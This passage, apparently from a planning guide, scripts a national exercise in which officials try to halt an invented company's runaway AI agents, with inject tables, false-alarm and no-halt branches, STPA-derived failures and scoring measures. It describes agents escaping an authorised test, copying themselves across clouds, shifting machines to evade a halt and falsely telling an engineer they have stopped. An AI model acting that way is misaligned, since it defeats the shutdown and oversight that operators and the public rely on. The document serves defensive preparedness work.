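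| 14 | 15:30 | Allied health minister | Lead agency | Hospitals report trouble with Alder's model; is it a cyberattack? | Check what staff may release, then answer | What can allies know? | Local |
| 15 | Day 2, 09:00 | Maintenance supplier | Water company | With four of the nine trained operators ill or exhausted, the supplier offers an untested AI model | Answer by noon | Accept, borrow operators or ask for Alder back? | Local |
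| 16 | 10:30 | University | Cyber agency | It has 60 copies under an old research agreement and will stop them if asked | Ask it to stop them; check the number | Is the university's word enough? | Core |
| 17 | 13:00 | A utility outside the exercise | E-ISAC and the utilities | Somebody is reading files in the same way as on day 1 | Search for similar activity; warn the cyber agency | Is the emergency over? | Core |
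| 18 | 15:00 | Alder | Lead agency | A repaired model, test results and a plan to restart in stages | Draft conditions by 17:00 | What must Alder show? | Core |
| 19 | Day 3, 09:30 | Cloud company B | Executives | The request in no. 11, with the control room's answer to no. 12 | Decide within 20 minutes | Switch off the data hall, or cut power more widely? | Core |
| 20 | 11:00 | Alder, government evaluators and a cabinet member | Executives | Alder wants to reopen at 18:00; the evaluators cannot find the cause; the cabinet member wants to halt every comparable model | Answer Alder; decide when to discuss the other models | Restart? | Core |

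If the players take every expected action, 300 copies can still act after Alder closes its service. That number falls to 180 after company A isolates its machines, to 100 after company B deals with its data hall, and to 40 after the university stops its copies.

A table like this is the short format of an events list. HSEEP also describes a long format with the words that actors and simulators should use. For the call from company B, the long format would give the caller's opening sentence and a few facts to reveal only if asked, for example that a hospital's payroll runs in the same hall. The caller needs these facts to answer the deputy minister's good questions properly.

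### Choices behind the script

GridEx players are used to alarming messages. The federal power agency WAPA quotes one from GridEx VI that told players the attackers' goal was to disrupt the grid in WAPA's area. The Alder messages never state a motive, because knowing the agents' goal would make the players' problem much easier.

Local planners need to be able to adapt the script to their own concerns. In *GridEx VIII Update*, Figuli (2025) asked each organisation in PJM's region to develop one to three injects. A utility could replace the water company with its own maintenance contractor, or play no. 12 as an actual order if it has a simulator. But it shouldn't change the account names or the number of copies, because players elsewhere will be comparing them.

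GridEx's executives meet after distributed play has ended, so someone else has to decide about the halt on the first day. This could be a serving or retired deputy minister. In the tabletop on the third day, the executives return to 13:30 on day 1 of the scenario and face the same data-hall decision. They should not hear what the deputy minister decided until they have answered.

The jump to day 12 keeps these decisions from splitting the script into many versions. If the deputy minister has the hall switched off, company B later brings it back without the 80 copies. If not, company B's staff sort the machines by hand over the next few days. Either way, the 80 copies are off by day 12, although the harm to the hall's other customers is greater in one case than in the other. Security Management reported that GridEx VII also jumped forward a week during distributed play, so that players could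 explore recovery and diesel shortages.

The first day runs in real time because hundreds of sites cannot easily speed up together. Alder's log search would take about six hours, so the planners have it begin at 05:00. But the script still lets players connect the break-ins with Alder in a little over two hours. Hugging Face and OpenAI took about nine days to make a similar connection, so the exercise is a poor basis for estimating how long attribution would take in a real incident.

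In the tabletop, the facilitator can move the clock forward whenever the executives want to wait. If they ask for a six-hour search, the facilitator can give them the result at once but must also report six more hours of break-ins. Otherwise the executives will learn that waiting does no harm.

### Who plays the AI

The simplest way to play Alder's agents is to follow a scripted timeline. RAND used one in its robot exercise, where Smith and colleagues could compare four groups because all of them received the same update about the agents. But the scriptwriters decide in advance what the agents will do, and therefore largely whether a halt will work. Agents on a fixed timeline also cannot respond to a halt by moving to another machine.

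A human team playing the AI can respond to the players' moves, as the attackers in Locked Shields do. But people tend to play to win and to pick the targets a human attacker would. Few would think of breaking into a company to learn how a test is scored, as OpenAI's agents did. A team of five also can't do 700 things at once. Players who face such a team may then expect a real AI to be cleverer, slower and more hostile than it would be.

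Planners could instead use a real model in a sealed simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 crisis games against each other, for a total of over 300 turns. Both sides chose at the same time each turn, and a model could bluff by signalling one action and taking another. A model playing Alder's agents could similarly tell an engineer that it had stopped while continuing on another machine.

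The choice of model would affect the result. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six language models the same briefings and options as human business students in four crisis simulations, and found distinct patterns of behaviour among the models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used eight models in another crisis game, notes that they are not a random sample of all models and that it has no direct human comparison. Both studies used models as political decision-makers. Using a model to play a runaway agent adds another problem, because the instruction to act like one may make it behave like a film villain.

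For a first exercise, a scripted timeline is best, with one controller who can use a few responses that the planners have written in advance. For instance, if company A isolates its machines before company B is ready, ten of B's copies might move to another data hall. The controller should not be free to invent a new ability for the AI because the players are doing well.

A model would be more useful before the exercise, when planners can run the script many times and look for routes they have missed. The original plan for *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* was 3,840 games, far more than people could play. The test model needs a closed network, dummy passwords and a person who can switch it off. It should also differ from any model the players use to analyse evidence.

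### If the players halt early

Suppose the cyber agency calls Alder after the cloud company's report, and Alder closes its service at 10:45. The controllers should not reopen it because the next injects were written for a running service. They drop Alder's request for a delay and bring forward the consequences for customers. The logs still arrive at 11:10, but the players use them to decide whether to continue the halt. Alder's lawyer can ask what evidence justified the halt and when it will end.

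Acting early should also help. The planners can write a rule in advance that the agents break into a third utility at 13:00 unless Alder's service has closed by noon. If controllers replaced a cancelled break-in with another disaster to keep people busy, players would learn that speed is pointless. The 300 copies outside Alder's service provide enough work.

### If the players never halt

Some groups will ask for more evidence all day. Before pressing them, controllers should check that the players understand the rules. Riecker (2020), in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, points out that when players do something unexpected, the organisers may have explained the rules badly. For example, a deputy minister may be waiting for permission to phone Alder when none is needed. A controller can explain that the call is allowed without advising anyone to make it.

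The staff then have two contingency injects. At 13:00 the third utility reports its break-in. At 14:30 the national security adviser asks for one page on why the government has not ordered a halt and what would change its mind. If the players send the page, the controllers should accept it as a decision not to halt. Adding damage until the players order a halt would show only that they will do so under enough pressure.

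Alder's engineers can still practise, because at 15:00 a controller tells them to assume, for a separate drill on a test copy, that an order has arrived. On the second day, all 1,000 copies are still running and the agents have reached eleven companies. The water company's inject also changes, because the company still has Alder's model and finds that it has been reading files it doesn't need. In the afternoon, Alder asks for a public statement that its service is safe, which is awkward for different reasons than a request to restart.

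The tabletop needs little change. The facilitator tells the executives to assume for their session that Alder has already closed its service, then starts with the data hall.

### If the alarm is false

In the third version, a criminal has stolen an API key from one of Alder's customers and is using Alder's agents to break into utilities. Alder never lost control of its model. The planners must choose between this version and the main one before play starts, and tell only the few staff who need to know. If they chose after watching the players, they could make any decision the players made look wrong.

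The first four injects use the same words in both versions. The versions first differ at 11:10, when Alder's log search shows that all the suspicious activity belongs to one paying customer, with typed instructions that name the utilities. This isn't conclusive, since agents can disguise their records. If somebody calls the customer, a controller playing its manager says the key belonged to an employee who left in the spring. The expected response is to revoke the key and any temporary passes, which stops the 30 copies working for the thief.

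A complete halt would also stop those 30 copies. The break-ins would end, and the players might take this as proof that the model had been out of control. So at 14:30 a utility reports that the same stolen passwords are being used again, this time through another developer's model. The players can conclude that a person is behind the attack, but the controllers don't tell them. Some players may reasonably still want to keep Alder closed because its agents are so useful to criminals. They would then need a new reason for the halt, and perhaps a different legal power.

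On the second day, the university's 60 copies and the missing 40 turn out to be harmless, and the familiar break-in at 13:00 leads to the thief. Alder asks for an immediate restart and a public correction. If the players halted its service, they have to decide who apologises to the hospitals. If they revoked only the key, Alder asks why its name appeared in a government warning. The executives receive the logs with the data-hall request, and in the final inject the evaluators report that they found no fault in the model.

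### Standing in for absent companies

If a cloud company declines to attend, a controller in the simulation cell can play it, but stand-ins are often too helpful. They answer on the first ring and have the facts in front of them. In the GridEx VII tabletop, a critical IT employee could not be reached. The person playing company B's night manager could likewise ignore the first two calls, then take 30 minutes to find the customer list.

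Two stand-ins may also give different answers to a question the planners did not foresee. HSEEP provides for a ground truth advisor, who keeps the scenario's details consistent during play. If a player asks whether the agents can read Alder's email, the advisor decides the answer and tells every controller.

### Keeping the exercise away from the real world

HSEEP's *Exercise Plan* (2020), FEMA's template for the document that players receive, requires players to begin and end every message with "This is an exercise". They may use only the contacts and methods in the exercise directory. The phrase "real-world emergency" signals to staff that something has actually gone wrong. A safety controller then helps decide whether to pause the exercise.

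These rules are a good start for a halt, but they depend on a person reading the message. Some employees now have AI agents that read their mail and act on it, and an agent might carry out a simulated order despite the marking. Players should use separate exercise mailboxes with no agent attached. The forged order at 11:40 needs the same marking as everything else. The marking will not reveal the forgery, because only the caller's identity is false.

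Nobody should type a shutdown command on a live system. HSEEP suggests a written extent-of-play agreement for each organisation, which could include this rule. The template also tells players to speak when they take an action, so an engineer can read the command aloud to an evaluator. An engineer who uses a test copy of the system should have passwords that work nowhere else.

A real incident could begin during play. Each developer should therefore keep one telephone number that the exercise never uses, and treat any order received on it as genuine. PJM held a telephone test 15 days before GridEx VIII and a test of its notification system a week before. Planners can use similar tests to check that no exercise message reaches a live operations desk.

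To protect markets, planners should check that no listed company has a name like Alder, which is fairly common, and change the name if one does. They should brief the stock exchange and the financial regulator before play. Alder's share price and the news stories should appear on a closed website, with a visible exercise label on every page because people may share screenshots. Players from listed companies should not discuss their own firms' shutdown times on the site.

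HSEEP advises leaving the type of threat out of the press release before an exercise, so that players do not learn the scenario. After a leak, that omission could make a rumour worse. The host should have a two-sentence statement ready, saying that an exercise about an invented company is under way and that nobody has ordered a real AI service to stop. A controller should play the reporter in the script, and any real journalists should watch with an escort.

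### Finding more injects with hazard analysis

Planners tend to write injects about failures they have already heard of. *STPA* (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from aviation and other dangerous industries, is a more systematic source. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then diagrams who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction or action, the analyst asks how it could cause harm and why that might happen.

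*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code outside. One action it examines is the company's security team shutting the agent down. The team could fail to do this, do it when no code had leaked, do it too late, or keep the agent off for too long. The following injects apply the same four failures to closing Alder's service.

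| What goes wrong | In the Alder case | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | Only a vice-president can approve the closure and is on a flight | A complication after the order |
| The action itself does harm | The duty engineer obeys a forged order | No. 6 |
| The timing or order is wrong | The engineer ends the processes before setting the required number of copies to zero | No. 9 |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The service stays closed after the repair, or reopens with old tasks still in the queue | No. 18 |

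Including a reason to delay the shutdown can improve an inject. In Mylius's example of a late shutdown, the security team lacks the authority to overrule research managers and believes that closer monitoring will be enough. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar misjudgement in June. For Alder, the product manager could email the duty engineer at 12:50 to say that the largest customer has a launch at 14:00, and ask whether the company could just watch the agents more closely.

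The diagram also shows where reports are missing. If no arrow runs from Alder's control screen back to the deputy minister, nobody has arranged to report that 700 new copies have started.

Mylius suggests that AI companies share such scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises. Companies may be reluctant, because the list would describe their weaknesses, but planners can make a rough version for Alder. Ten actions and four questions give 40 possibilities, many of them dull, so the planners should keep only those that test an objective. The method need not take a large team. In a Google pilot cited by Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents that the analysis would probably have prevented. That pilot was about service reliability, though, and nobody has shown that STPA makes exercises better.

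### A 90-minute version

A host short on time can use a much shorter script. E-ISAC has a ready-made tabletop with slides and facilitator notes, according to Graham. RAND's two-hour AI exercises took about 27 player hours each, based on Girven's total of more than 1,400 hours. A 90-minute session with twelve people would take 18 player hours.

| Minutes | What the facilitator presents | What the group decides |
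|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The rules, who is playing whom and the legal powers available | Nothing yet |
| 10–30 | The utilities' break-ins, the cloud company's call and Alder's logs | Whether to ask for a pause |
| 30–50 | Alder's offer to stop tomorrow and the draft order | Whether to wait, ask again or order a halt |
| 50–65 | Alder's 700 copies have stopped; company B needs an answer about its data hall | How wide to make the halt |
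| 65–80 | Day 13: 40 copies are still missing and Alder wants to reopen | Whether and how to restart |
| 80–90 | A blank sheet for each player | Which contact, fact or legal power was missing |

If the group has not ordered a halt by minute 50, the facilitator says that Alder has closed its service on its own initiative. The group can still decide that the data hall should stay on.

The short version leaves out the intelligence report and the severity form. Both are useful, but they encourage a long argument, like the one Shamir and colleagues observed, about whether the incident is a crisis. The facilitator should stop the first discussion after 20 minutes, even if the group has not agreed, and record its decision as "no halt yet".

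To test whether the order would reach anyone, which a discussion cannot show, the group could place one call to a real developer's out-of-hours desk at minute 50, with the developer's consent and the call properly marked as an exercise. The group would ask only who on duty can close a service, and the person who answers shouldn't have to do anything else. If nobody has answered by minute 65, the group has to choose its next step without knowing whether its order has arrived.

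## Measuring whether the exercise succeeded

Evaluators should give separate scores for how well the players carried out the steps, whether the halt would have worked, and whether anybody later fixed the problems the exercise exposed. Suppose the duty engineer at Alder, the invented AI company, verifies the halt order, closes the service in ten minutes and saves every log, but 300 copies of the model keep running elsewhere. The halt has failed even though the engineer did well. The exercise was still worth holding if the cloud companies then obtain Alder's customer list and practise using it.

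### How hosts rate themselves now

After GridEx V in 2019, the organisers rated objectives as "achieved" or "partially achieved". The second rating doesn't show whether the players nearly succeeded or barely started. NERC's report on GridEx VIII includes participation metrics, according to the American Public Power Association, but high turnout is weak evidence of how well people played.

For Cyber Storm IX, CISA published nine "key achievements" and eight findings, based on observation, questionnaires and debriefs. Many of the findings are usefully critical, but the achievements are less informative. The first is that the exercise strengthened preparedness "by exercising policies, processes, and procedures", a claim anyone could make about any exercise. The objectives were also hard to fail, because players can "examine" or "review" something without doing it well.

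Evaluators in FEMA's exercise programme, HSEEP, assign grades. HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) defines four, and the *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) from TRB, an American transport research body, uses almost the same definitions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | In the Alder case |
|---|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | Players met the objective, followed plans and laws, and did not disrupt other activities or add to safety risks | The engineer calls the agency back and closes the service on time |
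| S: performed with some challenges | The same, but evaluators saw ways to do it better | The engineer first tries two outdated phone numbers |
| M: performed with major challenges | Players met the objective but disrupted other activities, added to safety risks, or broke a plan or law | A cloud company stops its copies by switching off a hall that also runs a hospital's payroll |
| U: unable to be performed | Players did not meet the objective | 700 new copies start and nobody notices |

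HSEEP's *After Action Report Template* (2020) gives each capability a single grade. Even an M, "performed with major challenges", means the players met the objective, so a host could report an exercise graded entirely with Ms as a success.

The scale is also a poor fit for a halt. A halt disrupts other activities by design, and few organisations have a plan for one, so a strict evaluator could rarely award a P or an S. If the objective is to order a halt, a team that rightly decides against one gets a U, the same grade as a team that tried and failed. Planners can avoid this by wording the objective as "decide within 30 minutes whether to halt the model, and record the reasons".

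Evaluators should also note when players needed a contingency inject. Otherwise, a team that called Alder only after such a prompt could get the same grade as one that thought to do so unaided.

### Measures for a halt

Participants need to agree before the exercise starts on what counts as success. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects investigation and containment. Similarly, Alder might report success when it starts rejecting requests, while the cyber agency is still waiting for the last copy to stop.

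The time a halt takes is the sum of five stages:

**total time = detect + attribute + decide + execute + verify**

Suppose the agents leave their authorised test at 02:00 and the first utility notices a break-in at 09:00. The cyber agency connects it to Alder at 11:20, the deputy minister signs the order at 12:50, Alder closes its service at 13:10, and someone outside the company confirms this at 13:40. The stages last 420, 140, 90, 20 and 30 minutes, or 700 minutes in all.

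The script fixed most of that total. No utility could notice anything before the 09:00 inject, and Alder's logs did not arrive until 11:10. The players controlled only 150 minutes, made up of the last ten minutes of attribution and the three later stages. Evaluators should report that figure as the players' result and look first at the 90 minutes the officials took to decide.

The next measure is how much of the model stopped:

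**coverage = copies stopped ÷ copies running at the time of the order**

Alder stops all of its copies, which make up 70% of the total. The cloud companies stop 95% of their 20%, because ten copies have moved to another data hall. Coverage is 70 + 19 = 89%, and 110 copies are still running. Officials who know about only 900 copies would calculate 99%. Evaluators should record both figures, since the gap shows how misleading the minister's briefing was. They should also count again an hour later, in case copies have restarted.

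Coverage counts every copy equally, although one with an administrator's password could do more harm than fifty that summarise documents. If the ground truth lists what each copy can reach, evaluators can add a second figure that counts only copies with dangerous access.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful halts | Groups that halted without enough evidence ÷ groups that played the false alarm | 2 of 10 groups: 20% |
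| Critical services kept running | Hours in which services met an agreed minimum ÷ total service-hours | Five services over three hours, with one below its minimum for two hours: 13 ÷ 15 = 87% |
| Evidence preserved | Questions investigators can answer from the saved records ÷ questions asked | 6 of 10, because an engineer ended every process without freezing a copy: 60% |
| Time to a justified restart | Time of restart − time at which Alder met the conditions | Alder was ready at 17:00 and reopened at 09:00 the next day: 16 hours |

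The agreed minimum should reflect what makes a service critical. A gas company with a long queue of callers still does the part of its job that protects lives if staff pick out and answer every leak report. A negative restart time means Alder reopened too early, so evaluators must not treat it as a fast restart.

Combining these measures into one score would be a mistake, because somebody would have to decide how many hours of hospital disruption equal one surviving copy, and readers would not see that judgement.

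### Why a quicker halt can score worse

Suppose the 110 surviving copies start more copies of themselves, and their number doubles every six hours. The time they take to return to 1,000 is

6 × log₂(1,000 ÷ 110) ≈ 19 hours

The logarithm gives the number of doublings, about 3.2. Each time the players halve the number of surviving copies, they gain six hours. If only the 40 missing copies survive, the players have about 28 hours. The doubling time is invented, and real growth would slow when the agents ran out of servers they could rent or steal. Still, the calculation shows why the search for missing copies has to start at once.

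A quick team might close Alder's service after one hour but leave the cloud machines alone, so that 300 of 1,000 copies survive. A slower team might take four hours but stop 890. If the survivors start doubling as soon as the halt takes effect, the quick team faces 1,000 copies again a little over 11 hours into the incident, and the slower team after about 23 hours.

It makes little difference if the copies were already multiplying before the halt. At hour four, the quick team would face 476 copies and the slower team 175.

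A wider halt can be better even if the surviving copies never replicate. Evaluators can count *copy-hours*, the number of running copies multiplied by the hours they run. The table also includes a third team, which closes Alder's service after one hour and deals with the clouds after four hours.

| | Service only, after 1 hour | Service and clouds, after 4 hours | Service after 1 hour, clouds after 4 |
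|---|---|---|---|
| Copies left | 300 | 110 | 110 |
| Copy-hours in the first 12 hours | 4,300 | 4,880 | 2,780 |
| Copy-hours in the first 24 hours | 7,900 | 6,200 | 4,100 |

The quick team does better than the slower one over 12 hours but worse over 24, so planners should choose the measurement period before the exercise starts. The third team does best over both periods because it took the easy step without waiting for the difficult one.

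### Scoring a decision not to halt

In the false-alarm version of the script, where a thief is using Alder's agents, a group that never orders a halt may be right. Evaluators should judge that decision on the evidence the group had at the time, not on the outcome.

Both versions of the exercise begin with the same reports, so groups that halt the service at 11:00 have made the same decision on the same evidence and deserve the same grade, whether the emergency is real or a false alarm. Either group could justify halting if, based on the reports, the probability of a real emergency was above the 4% threshold given earlier.

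The evidence changes at 11:10, when Alder's logs point to a single customer. The group in the false alarm should consider reopening the service, and evaluators can time how long that takes. A group that closes the whole service after seeing the logs stops 700 copies in order to stop the thief's 30. It might have a good reason, such as signs that the agents have disguised their records, but it has to explain that reason.

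Some groups will avoid a wrongful halt only because they never decided anything. To identify them, evaluators can ask every group for a short note at each decision point, giving its probability estimate, the evidence behind it and what would change its mind. The notes' grader should not know which version the group played, because knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge a decision fairly.

Evaluators can also score the probability estimates with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. A lower score is better. The outcome is 1 if Alder really lost control and 0 if it did not. In the false alarm, an estimate of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 50% scores 0.25. In the real emergency, the 5% estimate would score about 0.90. A single score mostly reflects luck, but an average over many groups would show whether officials tend to be too alarmed or too calm.

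### One run, and players who expect a halt

A national exercise usually gives planners one result, and even several results are weak evidence that wrongful halts are rare. Suppose five groups play the false alarm and none orders a wrongful halt. If the true rate of wrongful halts were 45%, five clean runs would still occur about one time in 20. Ten clean runs would be equally likely if the true rate were about 26%.

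The 90-minute version of the script makes more runs practical. Ten groups of twelve could each play it twice in 360 player-hours, once as a real emergency and once as a false alarm, in random order and with different company names. If eight groups halt the AI in the real emergency and five do in the false alarm, the halt rates differ by 30 percentage points. If every group always halted it, they would all respond correctly to the real emergency, but the difference would be zero.

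Players also know they are in an exercise. In the earlier example, the victim's report raised the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 2%. A player who assumes that half of all AI exercises have a real loss of control in the script starts at 50%, and the same report raises that to 95%. Such a player will probably order a halt much faster than an official would in normal work. Planners can tell players what starting probability to assume, or hide the halt among several ordinary incidents, but they are unlikely to remove the effect completely.

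The execution time is doubtful too, because the engineer only reads the shutdown command aloud. Live tests of single steps can replace some of these guesses. Alder could time a shutdown on a test copy, a customer could revoke a dummy password, and the agency could ring the out-of-hours number unannounced. These tests don't show whether the whole sequence would work. If a halt needs five steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time.

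Evaluators may also grade the same action differently. One could give the engineer's slow call back an S and another an M. HSEEP recommends training evaluators and choosing people with experience of the function they watch. For the most important desks, planners could assign two evaluators who grade separately before they compare notes. Recordings would also help. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* notes that video allows a second evaluation, but says nobody knows whether exercise assessment techniques in general are effective, because research is lacking. If company lawyers object to recordings, evaluators could keep only the times of calls and decisions.

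### Whether exercises improve real responses

The most relevant evidence comes from health services. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester held a tabletop exercise about mass casualties. A week later, they held an operations-based exercise in which hospitals practised receiving patients. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

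Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not, but the two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94.

The type of exercise seems to have mattered. Of the 28 respondents who had played the operations-based exercise, 24 said it made a difference to their response, while five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop said the same of theirs. In the interviews, one staff member described learning to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and another said staff had fixed simple problems with the blood supply in the weeks before the attack.

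This evidence is less strong and less objective than Skryabina and colleagues say. The respondents volunteered and judged themselves, nobody compared patients' outcomes, and some of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. But comparing the two groups may understate the benefit, because staff who had practised also guided colleagues who had not. The interviews are the most convincing part because they connect particular decisions to what people had learned.

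There is little other research. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. The review itself examined how to design better exercises. Of the 15 studies it found, ten described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

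Countries that had held exercises together reported a better response to the 2009 flu pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. However, participants gave the exercises in the study their lowest rating for identifying key gaps, and finding gaps is one of the main reasons to rehearse a halt.

None of these studies concerns cyberattacks or AI, but the Manchester results support having people carry out some of the steps of a halt as well as discussing them. The benefit may depend on timing. The bombing came only two months after the exercises, and one responder doubted whether the practice would have helped as much after six. If a national exercise takes place every two years, an emergency at a random moment will come, on average, a year after the last exercise. Short telephone tests every few months could help people remember their part.

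### Whether anybody fixes the problems

After the first Cyber Storm exercise in February 2006, the Department of Homeland Security listed 66 follow-up activities. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed that the department had completed 42 of them, or 64%. The department had reported one more as complete without enough evidence, 16 were under way with no completion date, and 7 were planned.

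Meanwhile, the department had held the second Cyber Storm, where many of the same problems appeared, though players reported benefits such as updated contact lists. Coordination between agencies and unclear roles, both among the lessons of 2006, were still problems in the 2024 round. This suggests that a fix may not last unless somebody keeps testing it. It doesn't prove that nobody acted on the earlier lessons, because staff and policies had changed many times in between.

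Other American programmes have had similar trouble. HSToday reports that GAO identified 74 joint exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019, and found that the agencies did not routinely work together to monitor the results. FEMA tells exercise organisers to track every corrective action to completion, but it had no formal way to do so itself in 2020, according to Legis1. The Department of Homeland Security later set up a tracking system.

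Tracking corrective actions helps only if completing them fixes the problem. HSEEP's model corrective action for confusion between emergency services is a seminar, with deadlines for planning it and choosing whom to invite. An organiser could meet both deadlines without reducing the confusion. Hsu recommends repeating the relevant test after each fix, because completing a task doesn't prove that the problem is solved.

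The score for learning should therefore be

**problems fixed and successfully retested ÷ problems found**

Suppose the Alder exercise reveals 20 problems. Six months later, the people responsible have marked 15 as complete, but they have retested only 10, and 8 of those passed. The host could advertise a completion rate of 75%, but the learning score is 40%.

Each fix needs a deadline and a test that could fail. If only a vice-president can approve closing Alder's service, the improvement plan might give the duty engineer that authority by 1 March. The national cyber agency would then call Alder at 3 am in April, say that the call is an exercise, and ask whether the person who answers may close the service without waking anyone for approval.
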